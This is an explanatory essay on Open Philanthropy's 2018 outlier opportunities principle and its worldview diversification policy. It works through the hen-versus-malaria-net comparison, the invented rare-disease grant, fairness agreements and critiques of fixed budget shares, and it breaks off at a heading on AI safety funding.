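# The Outlier Opportunities Principle in Open Philanthropy's Worldview Diversification

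## Why does Open Philanthropy split its money between worldviews?

The outlier opportunities principle is a rule of thumb for dividing charitable money between worldviews, or competing views of what does the most good. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, proposed it in January 2018. Under the principle, a funder should take a chance to do an extraordinary amount of good according to one worldview, even if that means giving up an ordinary amount of good according to another. The principle is part of a broader policy called worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible, rather than only the one it favours most.

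Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, to causes as different as malaria vaccines, housing policy, factory farming and AI safety. The sums are growing fast. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the commitments to GiveWell's recommendations alone at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. The organisation advises on how to divide the money between causes, and Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decision on their own share.

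### Hens and malaria nets

Dividing money between causes means comparing them, and some comparisons hardly depend on evidence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, gave an example from the organisation's own work in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). GiveWell estimated that its top charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns pressing food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar.

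If the campaigns make each hen's life 25% better for two years, the gain is half a hen-year per bird. That comes to about 100 hen-years per dollar, or one cent per hen-year. If a hen-year counts as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity. If humans count 10 to 100 times as much as hens, the campaigns still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good. If hens count for nothing, the campaigns do no good. The campaigns and the charity do equal good per dollar only if a hen is worth about one ten-thousandth of a human, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right answer would fall in such a narrow range.

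The hen figure is less certain than it looks. In *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms*, Bollard (2016), who ran the farm animal programme, started from company pledges expected to keep roughly 125 million hens a year out of cages. He assumed that campaigners had brought the pledges forward by only five years, and divided by the $2.5 million or so that the campaigns had cost, which gave about 250 hens spared a year of caging per dollar. The figure falls to 38 if the costs also include $1.5 million of Open Philanthropy's own grants, and up to $12.5 million for a 2008 ballot measure and every undercover investigation of American egg farms. With the same 25% improvement, someone who counts hens and humans equally would then find the campaigns a little under 1,000 times as good as malaria nets. That is a tenth of the headline ratio, but the ranking stays the same for people who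 give a hen a tenth of a human's weight and for people who give it none.

The cost estimate for helping people has held up as a rough guide. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) set a minimum return of one year of healthy life per $100 for health grants, though this was not an estimate for one outstanding charity.

So the ranking depends on how much a hen's welfare counts, which research can inform but probably not settle. Rethink Priorities, a research group, reviewed 90 traits across 11 species and estimated a chicken's capacity for welfare at around 33% of a human's, according to Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained*. Someone who thinks we have special obligations to other humans can accept that estimate and still prefer the malaria nets.

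Karnofsky calls a position of this kind a "worldview", meaning a set of highly debatable, perhaps unresolvable, beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview combines opinions about facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a calculation built on guesses. Besides the split over animals, the most important division here is between longtermists and near-termists. Longtermists judge grants mainly by their effect on civilisation's long-term future and tend to favour work against global catastrophes, while near-termists judge grants by the good they do over roughly the coming decades.

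### One scale for everything

An obvious way to handle such doubts is to give each worldview a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. One can then use these credences to score every grant on a single measure of good, and fund whatever scores highest. Open Philanthropy called this the "default approach" in its January 2018 post *Update on Cause Prioritization at Open Philanthropy*. For example, suppose someone has 50% credence that a hen counts 1% as much as a human, and 50% credence that it counts for nothing. On average, a hen then counts 0.5% as much as a human. Helping 300,000 hens is equivalent to helping 1,500 people, so a grant that does this beats one that helps 1,000 people. A grant that helps 100,000 hens loses, because it is equivalent to helping only 500 people.

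Dividing belief between worldviews does not by itself divide the budget. At the 2016 prices, if a hen is worth 0.5% of a human, the cage campaigns do 50 times as much good as malaria nets, so all the money goes to the campaigns until they run short of good ways to spend it. Cutting the credence in the pro-hen view from 50% to 10% still leaves the campaigns ahead by ten to one. The outcome depends far more on how much good is possible under a worldview than on how likely the worldview is to be right. The gap is even larger with longtermism. Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2018, saw a chance of easily over 10% of coming to believe that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times what a simple count of lives saved today would imply. A tenth of a trillion is still 100 billion, and no near-term charity can compete with that on a common scale.

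There is a reasonable case for giving all the money to the worldview with the highest expected value, and Karnofsky made it before arguing for diversification. Investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. A foundation whose grants fail has done no good with that money, but it faces nothing like bankruptcy, so it can aim for the highest expected good. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right makes its expected value 100 times higher than theirs.

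Worldviews may be incommensurable, meaning that they share no scale on which to compare the kinds of value that matter on each. Averaging across them can then give opposite answers depending on the unit, even with the same credences. Suppose a funder gives 10% credence to an animal-inclusive view on which a hen is worth 1% of a human, and 90% to a human-centric view on which a hen is worth nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen is worth 0.1% of a human on average, which at the prices above is enough to favor spending on hens. Measured in hen lives, a human is worth 100 hens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric one, so the average is astronomical and favors spending on humans. Open Philanthropy found it more intuitive to measure in human lives but had no clear principle for preferring that unit.

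In 2016 this argument was one consideration among several. The organisation's current account of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, uses four worldviews and now calls the argument the most compelling reason to diversify. It also concedes that the underlying philosophy is controversial and that a budget divided this way will not maximise good by any single standard.

### The 2016 case for spreading

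Karnofsky originally argued that Open Philanthropy should split its money because there is unusually deep uncertainty about which worldview is right, and because additional money spent on any one worldview soon achieves much less.

Karnofsky expected that any of several worldviews might turn out to be best if the organisation simply thought better about information it already had, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it. He declined to follow those who hold that betting on the far future is right even if the case for doing so has a 99% chance of being misguided. Allowing for doubts about the expected-value method itself, he judged the plausible worldviews to be "in the same ballpark of expected value". The post doesn't derive this judgement, though much of what follows depends on it. The judgement also fits poorly with the hens example,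 where a change of moral view changes the answer by a factor of thousands.

Karnofsky thought that in a field such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities, help the field grow and draw in other donors. His rough intuition was that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. He named cash transfers to poor people as an exception, because there is always another poor household to pay and so they show little sign of diminishing returns.

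Together, the two claims imply that splitting the budget can do more good than giving it all to one worldview, even when that worldview is better than the others. Suppose one of ten worldviews is 5 times as good as each of the other nine. Let one unit be the good that a tenth of the budget does under any of those nine.

- The whole budget goes to the best worldview: ten times the money does twice the good, so 2 × 5 = 10 units.
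- A tenth of the budget goes to each: 5 + (9 × 1) = 14 units.

Splitting the money evenly does 1.4 times as much good as giving it all to one worldview. Karnofsky did not recommend an even split, and it isn't the best one in this example. If the ten-for-two rule holds at every level of spending, the ideal split gives the best worldview a little over half the budget and produces about 15.7 units of good.

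The case for splitting the money is stronger if the ranking of worldviews contains errors. In a footnote, Karnofsky supposes that one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units, another is worth nothing, and nobody knows which. A funder who spreads money across all ten is certain to fund the most valuable one and gets at least 1,008 units, while a funder who concentrates on one has a one-in-ten chance of picking it and averages about 208.

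All of these calculations add up good across worldviews, which is impossible if the worldviews are incommensurable. For that situation Karnofsky had a different argument, loosely modelled on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". He imagined each worldview as a person whose values no amount of reflection will change, and had these people bargain over the use of money before any of them knows who will have it. They might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more than the others will fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By the ten-for-two rule, the deal reduces the good done for the richest person's favourite cause from two units to one, and raises it from zero to one for everyone else's. With ten people who are equally likely to get the money, each can expect 0.2 units without the deal and one unit with it.

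The great advantage of this bargain is that nobody has to compare their own kind of good with anyone else's. But someone must still decide which worldviews are plausible enough to take part, and the veil of ignorance doesn't help with that.

The remaining reasons are practical. Karnofsky thought it very possible that in ten years a different worldview would look much stronger than the rest, and a funder with experienced staff already in the field could then expand quickly. This is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open. Breadth should also make the organisation useful to donors whose best guess differs from its own. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, out of more than $1 billion in all, though the totals don't show whether breadth attracted them. A funder that backs long shots in ten unrelated fields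 also has a fair chance of at least one success, so if all of them failed, that would suggest something is wrong with its judgement. It would learn much less from a single failed long shot. These are good reasons to keep a foothold in each field, but they give little guidance on how large it should be.

### How far the argument reaches

Karnofsky thought someone with $100 or even $100,000 a year to give should not diversify, and neither should someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

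A more serious limit applies to large and uncertain funders too. Karnofsky wrote that the expected-value argument holds only for worldviews of reasonably similar value. If one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better, that probably outweighs diminishing returns. In the ten-worldview example, concentrating the money on the best worldview and spreading it evenly both yield 18 units when the best is 9 times as good as the others. When it is 100 times as good, concentrating yields 200 units and spreading yields 109. At 1,000 times, even the ideal division of a $100 million budget, on the same curve, would leave the other nine worldviews a total of about $46,000.

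The disputed comparisons tend to produce gaps of that size. On the 2016 figures, helping hens is at least 100 times as cost-effective as malaria nets if a hen counts for 1% as much as a human, and the longtermist estimates are far higher. A funder who followed these estimates would have to turn down a chance to save human lives at a tiny fraction of the usual cost if helping hens were still more cost-effective. Open Philanthropy proposed the outlier opportunities principle for that case.

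## What does the outlier opportunities principle say?

In a January 2018 Open Philanthropy post, Karnofsky described the default approach of scoring every grant on one scale and raised four objections to it. The last is the outlier opportunities principle. It applies to a funder that finds two worldviews highly plausible and is deeply uncertain between them. If the funder can do "a huge, and in some sense 'unusual' or 'outlier,' amount of good" by the standards of one worldview while giving up a fairly modest and normal amount of good by the standards of the other, it should do so.

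The term "outlier opportunities principle" does not appear in Karnofsky's 2016 post on worldview diversification. Karnofsky came closest to the idea when he wrote that Open Philanthropy tended to make any grant that looked strong by the standards of its own cause or worldview, so long as it also had a reasonable chance of competing with grants elsewhere. At the time, there was enough money for every such grant. The 2018 principle deals with situations in which funding one thing means not funding another.

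### The conditions

The gain has to be huge, and also unusual compared with the gains from other grants that a supporter of the same worldview could make. For someone who gives moral weight to hens, campaigns against cages do a huge amount of good, but an ordinary campaign is not an outlier because every million dollars spent on these campaigns does that much good.

The loss has to be modest and normal, meaning the funder gives up a little of something it can buy at any time. Suppose $1 million would secure a national ban on cages, and the chance will not come again. The principle gives no reason to spend that money on helping people instead, however good the opportunity, because the funder would be giving up one outlier opportunity for another.

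The funder also has to find both worldviews highly plausible and be deeply uncertain between them. Uncertainty about whether hens are conscious doesn't qualify. In a footnote to the 2018 post, Karnofsky considered people who give hens no weight because they believe hens are not conscious. He saw no evidence that could justify high confidence in that belief, and he thought the default approach was the right way to handle doubts about it. Supporters of the human-centred worldview he wanted to protect have different reasons. They may think that we have special obligations to other humans, or they may distrust any calculation that relies on guesses about how much a hen matters. Another of his four objections was that the default approach overrides this distrust by using such a calculation.

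Either worldview can be A, but the principle mostly helps the one that scores lower on the common scale, because the other already gets the money.

### The rare-disease grant

Karnofsky illustrated the principle with an invented case. A funder has $100 million to divide between cage-free reforms and GiveWell's top charities. The reforms improve 1,000 hen-years per dollar (for example, 200 hens' lives for five years each). The charities improve one year of human life by the same amount for every $500. Either could easily use the full $100 million at these rates. The funder values a hen-year at 0.5% of a human year, so each dollar spent on the reforms does as much good as improving 5 human years, compared with 0.002 for the charities. The reforms are therefore 2,500 times as cost-effective.

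The funder then finds a promising treatment for a rare disease. It would improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, and nobody else will pay for it.

| Use of $1 million | Hen-years improved | Human years improved | Good on the common scale, in human years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free reforms | 1 billion | 0 | 5 million |
| Rare-disease treatment | 0 | 2 million | 2 million |
| GiveWell's top charities | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

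The treatment is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual human-centred grant. The funder would need $1 billion, ten times its budget, to do as much good through ordinary charities. But the treatment is only 40% as cost-effective as the reforms on the common scale, so a funder who follows the default approach turns it down. That funder would choose it only if it cost less than $400,000. Funding the treatment takes 1% of the budget and lowers the total good from 500 million human years to 497 million, a loss of 0.6%. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for accepting that loss.

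His 2016 argument from diminishing returns doesn't justify the grant, because the hundredth million spent on the reforms does as much good as the first. A funder who makes the grant does less good on the common scale, so they need another reason to make it.

Karnofsky mostly appealed to intuition. He suggested that some version of the principle might follow from the idea that worldviews share no common scale, but he noted its intuitive appeal separately because people can accept the principle while rejecting any particular argument for it. Intuition is a weak reason to override a calculation, but this calculation depends on the 0.5% figure. If that figure is an average of 1% and zero, the funder is either giving up 10 million human years' worth of good to gain 2 million, or gaining 2 million while giving up nothing. Nobody knows which is true, and the average hides how different the two possibilities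 are.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, called the principle inelegant. He would rather funders decided how much results in one cause are worth relative to results in another, and applied those values consistently. His proposal fits the rare-disease case quite well. Paying for the treatment implies that a human year is worth more than 500 hen-years, and refusing to fund the ordinary charities implies that it is worth less than 500,000. Any value between the two justifies both decisions without a special principle. If the funder had valued a hen-year at 0.1% of a human year instead of 0.5%, the default approach would have funded the treatment. So perhaps the intuition only shows that 0.5% was too high.

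The two methods lead to different decisions if treatments this good become common. A funder with a fixed value of 0.1% should then move all its money to them for as long as they last. Under the principle, the treatments would no longer count as outliers, and the money would go back to the hens, even though only the rarity of the trade between hens and people has changed. Sempere regards this inconsistency as a flaw, since a funder that trades at different rates at different times can end up with less of everything. Someone who doubts that a correct rate exists can reply that one rare grant takes 1% of the budget from the hens, while a steady supply of such grants would take all of it.

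Sempere concedes that funders can't yet estimate relative values across causes. He describes estimation as fairly advanced in global health, nascent in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative longtermist work. He proposes paying for better estimates, which he thought would cost under $10 million. That seems cheap for a funder of this size, but better estimates would not settle whether we owe more to humans than to hens.

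### Two uses

Karnofsky used the principle to argue for dividing the funder's money into buckets, each spent by the standards of one worldview. He pointed out that an equal split between a human-centred bucket and an animal-inclusive one would fund the outliers of both. In his example, the treatment is easily the best thing a $50 million human-centred bucket could buy.

But with an equal split, the hens lose 50 billion improved hen-years, instead of the 1 billion they lose when $1 million goes to the treatment. The other $49 million in the human-centred bucket would improve 98,000 human years, less than a twentieth of what the treatment achieves with $1 million. Taken alone, the principle supports setting aside enough for the treatment, but not half the budget. Karnofsky called the equal split blunt and unprincipled, and treated it only as a starting point.

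A funder that already has buckets can also use the principle to move money between them. In the summary at the top of the 2018 post, Open Philanthropy said that more capital should go to worldviews with more outstanding or "outlier" opportunities by their own standards, and presented this as a deal that worldviews might make if they were separate agents. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the principle in much the same way. She compared the worldviews to relatives or business partners who help when one of them is in surprisingly great need. She said a worldview with surprisingly good opportunities should get a bonus, but added that Karnofsky might put it differently.

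Moving money between buckets matters only when an outlier is too big for its own bucket. The human-centred bucket can fund a $1 million treatment by dropping $1 million of ordinary grants, which would have improved 2,000 human years. If the treatment could instead use $60 million at the same rate, the human-centred bucket could provide only $50 million, and the other $10 million would have to come from the animal-inclusive bucket. That $10 million would improve 20 million human years instead of 10 billion hen-years, which is a fifth of what the animal-inclusive bucket would otherwise achieve. It isn't obvious whether losing a fifth counts as a modest sacrifice.

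### How rare, and how modest?

Karnofsky gave no threshold for an outlier. The treatment in his example is 1,000 times as good as its peers, so it clearly qualifies. A grant ten times as good as its peers would improve 20,000 human years for $1 million, and the hens would lose just as much as they would from funding the treatment. People could reasonably disagree about whether that grant is an outlier.

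The standard of comparison also varies. In the example, Karnofsky compared the treatment with the best opportunities that a funder meets in normal circumstances. Cotra had in mind the record of what the funder has seen in each worldview since it started giving. If a grant would buy far more reduction in existential risk per dollar than anything seen before, she said, "you just kind of want to seize on it". A record is easier to consult than an idea of normal circumstances, but it depends on how long the funder has been looking. An early grant in a new field can beat all earlier ones simply because there were so few.

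Estimates far above the usual range are also more likely to be mistaken. Karnofsky accepted in a 2016 footnote that allowing for such errors would narrow the gap between cage-free campaigns and malaria nets, though he couldn't say by how much. If the treatment turned out to do a hundredth of the good expected, it would be only ten times as good as an ordinary grant. A funder that looks for outliers will find many errors among them, and would be wise to check the figures before giving anything up.

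It is just as hard to say what makes a sacrifice modest. The treatment costs 1% of the budget, which sounds small, but that money could otherwise improve a billion hen-years. The principle also deals with one opportunity at a time and sets no limit on the total, so thirty such grants could take 30% of the budget. A strict standard of rarity would keep the total down, but how far would depend on the threshold, which Karnofsky left open.

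He admitted that it was unclear how to apply the principle in practice, but suggested that the first dollars a funder spends on any worldview might often count as an outlier opportunity. He meant the minimum needed to hire staff, explore the field, fund the very best grants and advise other donors. In 2016 he had seen a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues informed enough to give feedback, but thought that returns to additional staff diminished quickly. The grants cost much more than the staff. According to the 2018 post, being a major funder in some policy causes, able to attract the best staff and grantees, cost about $20 million a year.

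This would turn a rule about rare grants into a rule about the minimum size of a programme, which is much easier to budget for. But first dollars are probably not outliers on the scale of the rare-disease treatment. If Karnofsky's ten-for-two rule held at every level of spending, the first 1% of a budget would do a quarter of the good, so each of those dollars would do 25 times as much good as the average dollar. A multiple of 25 is a strong reason to start a programme, but it is far below 1,000. Karnofsky called the suggestion highly debatable in any specific case.

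### Worldviews with low standards

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, raised a difficulty with judging worldviews on their own terms. He imagined a worldview on which helping just one person is fantastically good. Its supporters help one person and conclude that they are doing extremely well. A funder that rewards success by a worldview's own standards would then seem to owe them more money.

Cotra agreed that this would be a mistake. She said in Wiblin and Harris's interview that Open Philanthropy first decides which worldviews to include, looking for ones that are impartial, focused on other people and sensitive to how much good is at stake. It excludes the view that charity starts at home, which holds that people should help those they know, their own community or their own country. Only the worldviews it includes can benefit from agreements with the others and be considered for extra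 money when their opportunities are surprisingly good.

The wording of the principle answers part of Wiblin's objection. If helping one person is fantastically good, then fantastically good opportunities come along every day and are not outliers. More generally, a worldview that rates common opportunities this highly will rarely produce an outlier. The plausibility gate is still needed for worldviews that place great value on something rare but trivial. For example, someone who thought it supremely important to restore one particular lighthouse would have an outlier opportunity whenever it came up for sale, and only a judgement about plausibility could rule it out.

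That judgement is not clear-cut, even among people who share Cotra's aims. She could seriously imagine admitting a worldview centred on economic growth. She was also drawn to one centred on improving civic institutions, but thought it probably should not be admitted, and she expected her colleagues to judge differently. In 2018 the organisation funded science largely for practical benefits that cut across its main worldviews, but as Coefficient Giving it now lists scientific and technological progress as a separate worldview.

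The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends worldview diversification in *The train to crazy town* (2026). He argues that when each worldview gets a fixed share of the budget, one admitted by mistake gets only its small share, whereas under expected-value maximisation it could take over the whole budget. This protection is weaker if the funder also moves money towards outliers, because supporters of a mistaken worldview can then ask for more than their share whenever they find an opportunity they consider extraordinary.

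## How does the principle work alongside the other rules for dividing money?

The outlier opportunities principle can justify moving money between worldviews, but it gives no starting point for how much each should have. In the same 2018 post, Open Philanthropy listed several other considerations for setting each worldview's share, but it had not settled on a way to combine them. Staff would each write down their preferred split and discuss their differences before the funders decided.

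### Setting the size of a bucket

The simplest approach is to divide the money by credence, which Open Philanthropy suggested measuring as the probability that the funder would endorse a worldview after long reflection. A worldview with a 20% probability would get about 20% of the money, however good its opportunities are.

That share can change a great deal once the funder considers the total value at stake, meaning how much good it could do if the worldview is right. In the post's example, a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, and B's opportunities, if B is correct, are 1,000 times as good as A's if A is correct. On a common scale, a dollar spent on B has 250 times the expected value of a dollar spent on A (0.2 × 1,000 against 0.8 × 1), so the default approach would give B all the money. Dividing the money by credence alone would give B 20%. Open Philanthropy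 expected to choose something in between, but did not say where. It acknowledged in a footnote that incommensurability makes even a compromise hard to work out.

For hens and humans, this adjustment works against the outlier principle. The adjustment gives more money to the animal-inclusive worldview because far more good may be at stake, while the principle moves a little back whenever an opportunity like the rare-disease treatment appears.

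Open Philanthropy also planned some minimum amounts that did not depend on credence. About 10% of its capital would go to "straightforward charity", which plainly aims to help the less fortunate and does not rely on exotic or speculative claims. In practice, this meant following GiveWell's recommendations. If the other buckets already included that much for such work, the minimum would add nothing. Karnofsky admitted he had no highly satisfying argument for it. He thought such costly gifts would give people a reason to trust the funder's values, and other board members would have worried more about self-deception without them. He considered less than 1% clearly too little, and more than half clearly too much if other opportunities seemed likely to do far more good.

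Half of the 10% would be a fixed 5% of each year's giving. GiveWell could spend the other half whenever it would do the most good, and chose a pace that would use it up in about five years. After some adjustments, this led to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for about five years or more, because Open Philanthropy wanted to keep expert staff and advisers who could recognise good opportunities for any worldview. These minimums protect the first dollars spent in a field, which Karnofsky thought might often go to outlier opportunities, without anyone having to show that they do.

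The organisation wanted budgets to change gradually, especially when falling, so that specialist staff could plan ahead and it could keep its implicit commitments to grantees. A funder that has promised steady budgets has less money free when an outlier opportunity appears.

Finally, each bucket would have its own funding bar. Open Philanthropy had previously used a single benchmark to decide whether to make a grant or save the money. Under the new plan, it would compare a grant with the last dollar that the same bucket would otherwise spend. Open Philanthropy later published a bar of this kind for its global health and wellbeing grants. With separate bars, nobody routinely compares the last dollar in one bucket with the last dollar in another, so the funder can miss gains from moving money between them.

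### Fairness agreements

Fairness agreements extend the veil-of-ignorance bargain from Karnofsky's 2016 post. The funder acts as if the worldviews had made a deal before learning which of them had the best opportunities. In Open Philanthropy's example, a longtermist and a near-termist agree to allocate extra money based on the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next 100 years. The longtermist gets the money if the risk turns out to be above one level, and the near-termist gets it if the risk is below another.

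An invented example shows why both might agree. Two people each have 50 units of money. One will find opportunities worth 10 per unit, and the other will find opportunities worth 1 per unit. If each keeps their money, the lucky one does 500 worth of good and the unlucky one does 50. If the unlucky one gives the lucky one 30 units, they do 800 and 20 instead.

| Expected good for one person | 50% chance of being lucky | 5% chance of being lucky |
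|---|---|---|
| Each keeps 50 units | 275 | 72.5 |
| 30 units go to the lucky one | 410 | 59 |

At even odds, the deal raises what each person can expect by about half. Someone with a 5% chance of being lucky would refuse, because they would almost always be the one giving money away. The break-even chance is one in eleven, or about 9%.

Different terms could still suit both. Suppose the person with the 5% chance gives up only 10 units when unlucky, but receives all 50 of the other's units when lucky. That person's expected good rises from 72.5 to 88, and the other's rises from 477.5 to 570. The right terms therefore depend on the prior, the odds people would assign before learning the facts.

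Open Philanthropy was "quite unsettled" about how to find such terms. It mentioned several formal methods, including minimax relative concession, which minimizes the largest proportional sacrifice made by any party. It also considered adjusting for what other donors do. If two worldviews were equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of them, that would be a reason to give more to the other.

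A funder also has to reconstruct its prior expectations long after learning the facts. In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, Cotra said this made her reluctant to put too much money into fairness agreements. She asked whether the number of animals suffering on factory farms is higher or lower than one should have expected. It seemed horrifyingly large to her, but someone who understood the incentives at the start of the Industrial Revolution might have predicted it.

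The problem is stranger for longtermists, who, before knowing the size of the universe, would have traded nearly all their influence in small universes for as much as possible in the largest. Our universe is big, but it could have been far bigger, so a literal reading of the agreement would leave them with almost nothing. Cotra thought this justified taking some money from the longtermist worldview, but not all of it.

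Cotra's favourite solution was to use what people at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected in about 2010. If they were later surprised by how easy it was to help chickens, the animal-inclusive worldview should get more money. Wiblin objected that privileging those people's opinions seemed arbitrary. Cotra also suggested agreeing now on how future surprises should change the shares, which avoids guessing what people would have thought in the past. She personally suggested that about a quarter of the money should follow fairness considerations, with only part of that quarter depending on questions such as the number of stars.

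She regarded outlier opportunities as a particularly easy case of the same idea, because a funder can tell what to expect from the grants it has already seen. The idea gives supporters of worldview B a reason to accept a loss, since they would have wanted the same help if the outlier had been theirs. But that reason weakens if outliers keep turning up for worldview A. Supporters of B are then in the position of the person with the 5% chance, and should ask for better terms. Karnofsky's wording of the outlier principle makes no exception for this case.

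### Do fixed shares waste money?

A funder may gain by moving money between buckets even when no opportunity is exceptional. Sempere illustrated his objection to inconsistent trades with a simple scheme that gives each cause the same amount every year.

Sempere measures the good done by two causes in "greens" and "reds". In the first year, the last grant to the red cause yields 3 reds, and the same money could have bought 5 greens. In the second year, opportunities get worse for green and better for red. He gives no figures for that year, but suppose the last green grant yields 4 greens and the same money could have bought 4 reds.

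| Change | Greens | Reds |
|---|---|---|
| Year one: move money from red to green | +5 | −3 |
| Year two: move it back | −4 | +4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |

Both causes end up better off. The funder's original choices are also inconsistent. In the first year it prefers 3 reds to 5 greens, so a green is worth at most 0.6 reds. In the second year it prefers 4 greens to 4 reds, so a green is worth at least one red.

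A rule triggered only by outliers would miss this gain. In the first year of Sempere's example, the green bucket makes grants that yield 10 greens for the same money, so the extra grant that yields 5 is worse than its usual grants. This will normally be the case, because a bucket funds its best opportunities first and the remaining ones are mediocre by its standards. To find such gains, someone has to compare what the last dollar achieves in each bucket, which the separate funding bars discourage.

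In the comments on Sempere's post, Richard Ngo replied that the problem has little to do with worldviews, because a funder with only one worldview would waste money in the same way if it spent a constant amount every year. He proposed letting each worldview save for later years or borrow from them. This works in the example, where the green bucket borrows from its second year, gaining 5 greens and losing 4, while the red bucket saves from its first year, losing 3 reds and gaining 4. The funder spends the same total each year, and neither worldview gives up anything for the other.

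Sempere called this a good point, but replied that borrowing would not allow some other trades, such as bets in which a worldview stakes its whole budget. He also still disliked exchange rates that depend on circumstances.

The 2018 plan already allowed for some of what Ngo suggested. Each bucket would hold capital that staff could grant or save for later. But the preference for gradual changes limited how much spending could change from year to year. Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, gave a good reason for that limit. If annual funding for animal welfare swung between $100 million, $20 million and $300 million, organisations would struggle to get started and survive. Sempere agreed and suggested rebalancing every few years. That would protect grantees and respond to lasting shifts in opportunities, but it would miss the one-year change in the example.

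Michael St. Jules objected that Sempere's preferred remedy, estimating relative values across causes, assumed away most of the problem, because people who are uncertain between moral theories have no uncontroversial scale for measuring them all. Sempere answered that Open Philanthropy had a sole funder, who could reflect on how much he valued different outcomes. Ngo pointed out that one person can hold several worldviews. The lack of a common scale is a serious objection to Sempere's remedy, but the waste he identified remains, since both causes gain in the example however many reds a green is worth.

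Sempere also imagined a world with only one animal left, a koala. A funder with a fixed share for animals would spend it all on the koala, even though the money could do far more for people. St. Jules replied that this is a reason to define buckets by worldview instead of by cause. Open Philanthropy had an animal-inclusive bucket but not an animal-only one. Supporters of the animal-inclusive worldview also care about people, so they would spend the money on people once there was little left to do for animals. Sempere accepted this as well.

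### Trading between worldviews

St. Jules favoured an approach that lets worldviews trade without a common scale, though he thought it still had problems to work out. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), the philosopher Harry Lloyd imagines each moral theory as a person who is certain that the theory is true. Each person owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. These people can spend their shares as they like, or trade and make contracts with each other.

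In Lloyd's first case, a banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. Neither imagined owner can gain by trading, so 60% of the donations go to health and 40% to climate. Lloyd finds this intuitively plausible, but standard theories of moral uncertainty imply a different split. Someone who follows the theory they find most likely gives everything to health, as does someone who maximises expected value if each charity is five times as valuable as the other according to the theory that favours it.

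Trade becomes useful in his second case, where Kathleen must choose both a career and where to donate. One theory implies that the world most needs her climate research, and the other that it most needs her donations to global health. The owner who cares about health can trade some of Kathleen's working hours to the other owner for money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence alone would suggest, and gives all her donations to health charities.

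Dividing money in proportion to credence may look more like a habit than a principle. Lloyd notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund do the reverse. He replies that his intuition about the banker survives reflection far better than any intuition he has for splitting money this way under factual uncertainty. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observed in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like the proportional rule, and suggested that the rule might even be part of common sense, at least when the charities are independent of each other.

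Lloyd acknowledges that Karnofsky's 2016 and 2018 posts had sketched some of these ideas. But in Lloyd's model, an owner who gives up money expects something in return, whereas under the outlier principle one side accepts a loss. In practice, an outlier's supporters can often offer a lot in return. If the human-centred bucket were $10 million short for a treatment as good as the one in Karnofsky's example, it could borrow the money from the animal-inclusive bucket and later repay $20 million that it would have spent on ordinary charities. Both worldviews' supporters would benefit. A sacrifice is necessary only if the human-centred bucket can't repay the loan or nobody can enforce repayment.

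### What became of the 2018 rules

The 2018 rules didn't account for funders' limited attention. When Good Ventures narrowed its giving, it explained that working in so many areas had taken too much of its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made this decision, and accepted that it was very likely "leaving significant opportunities for impact on the table". A funder that leaves a field to save time and energy will miss any outliers there, however good they are by the standards of a worldview it finds plausible.

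In its annual review, *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it looks for causes that offer clear opportunities for progress, including some that other donors already fund well and some that receive almost nothing. This helps it choose causes, but it doesn't determine how much money each worldview should get.

Coefficient Giving lists four worldviews in its current policy statement: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. It generally divides money between them by how credible or well supported it finds each one overall, and says it has no precise formula. Of the 2018 rules, this approach is closest to dividing money by credence.

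The statement draws on Karnofsky's 2016 article but mentions neither the outlier principle nor fairness agreements. It gives no reason for leaving them out, and advisers could still use them when recommending particular budgets. But if shares depend only on credibility, a worldview gets no extra money when its opportunities turn out surprisingly good.

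## What has the principle meant for AI safety funding?

Longtermists and near-termists can both appeal to outliers, and Karnofsky's 2018 post contains an argument for each side.

### An argument for each side

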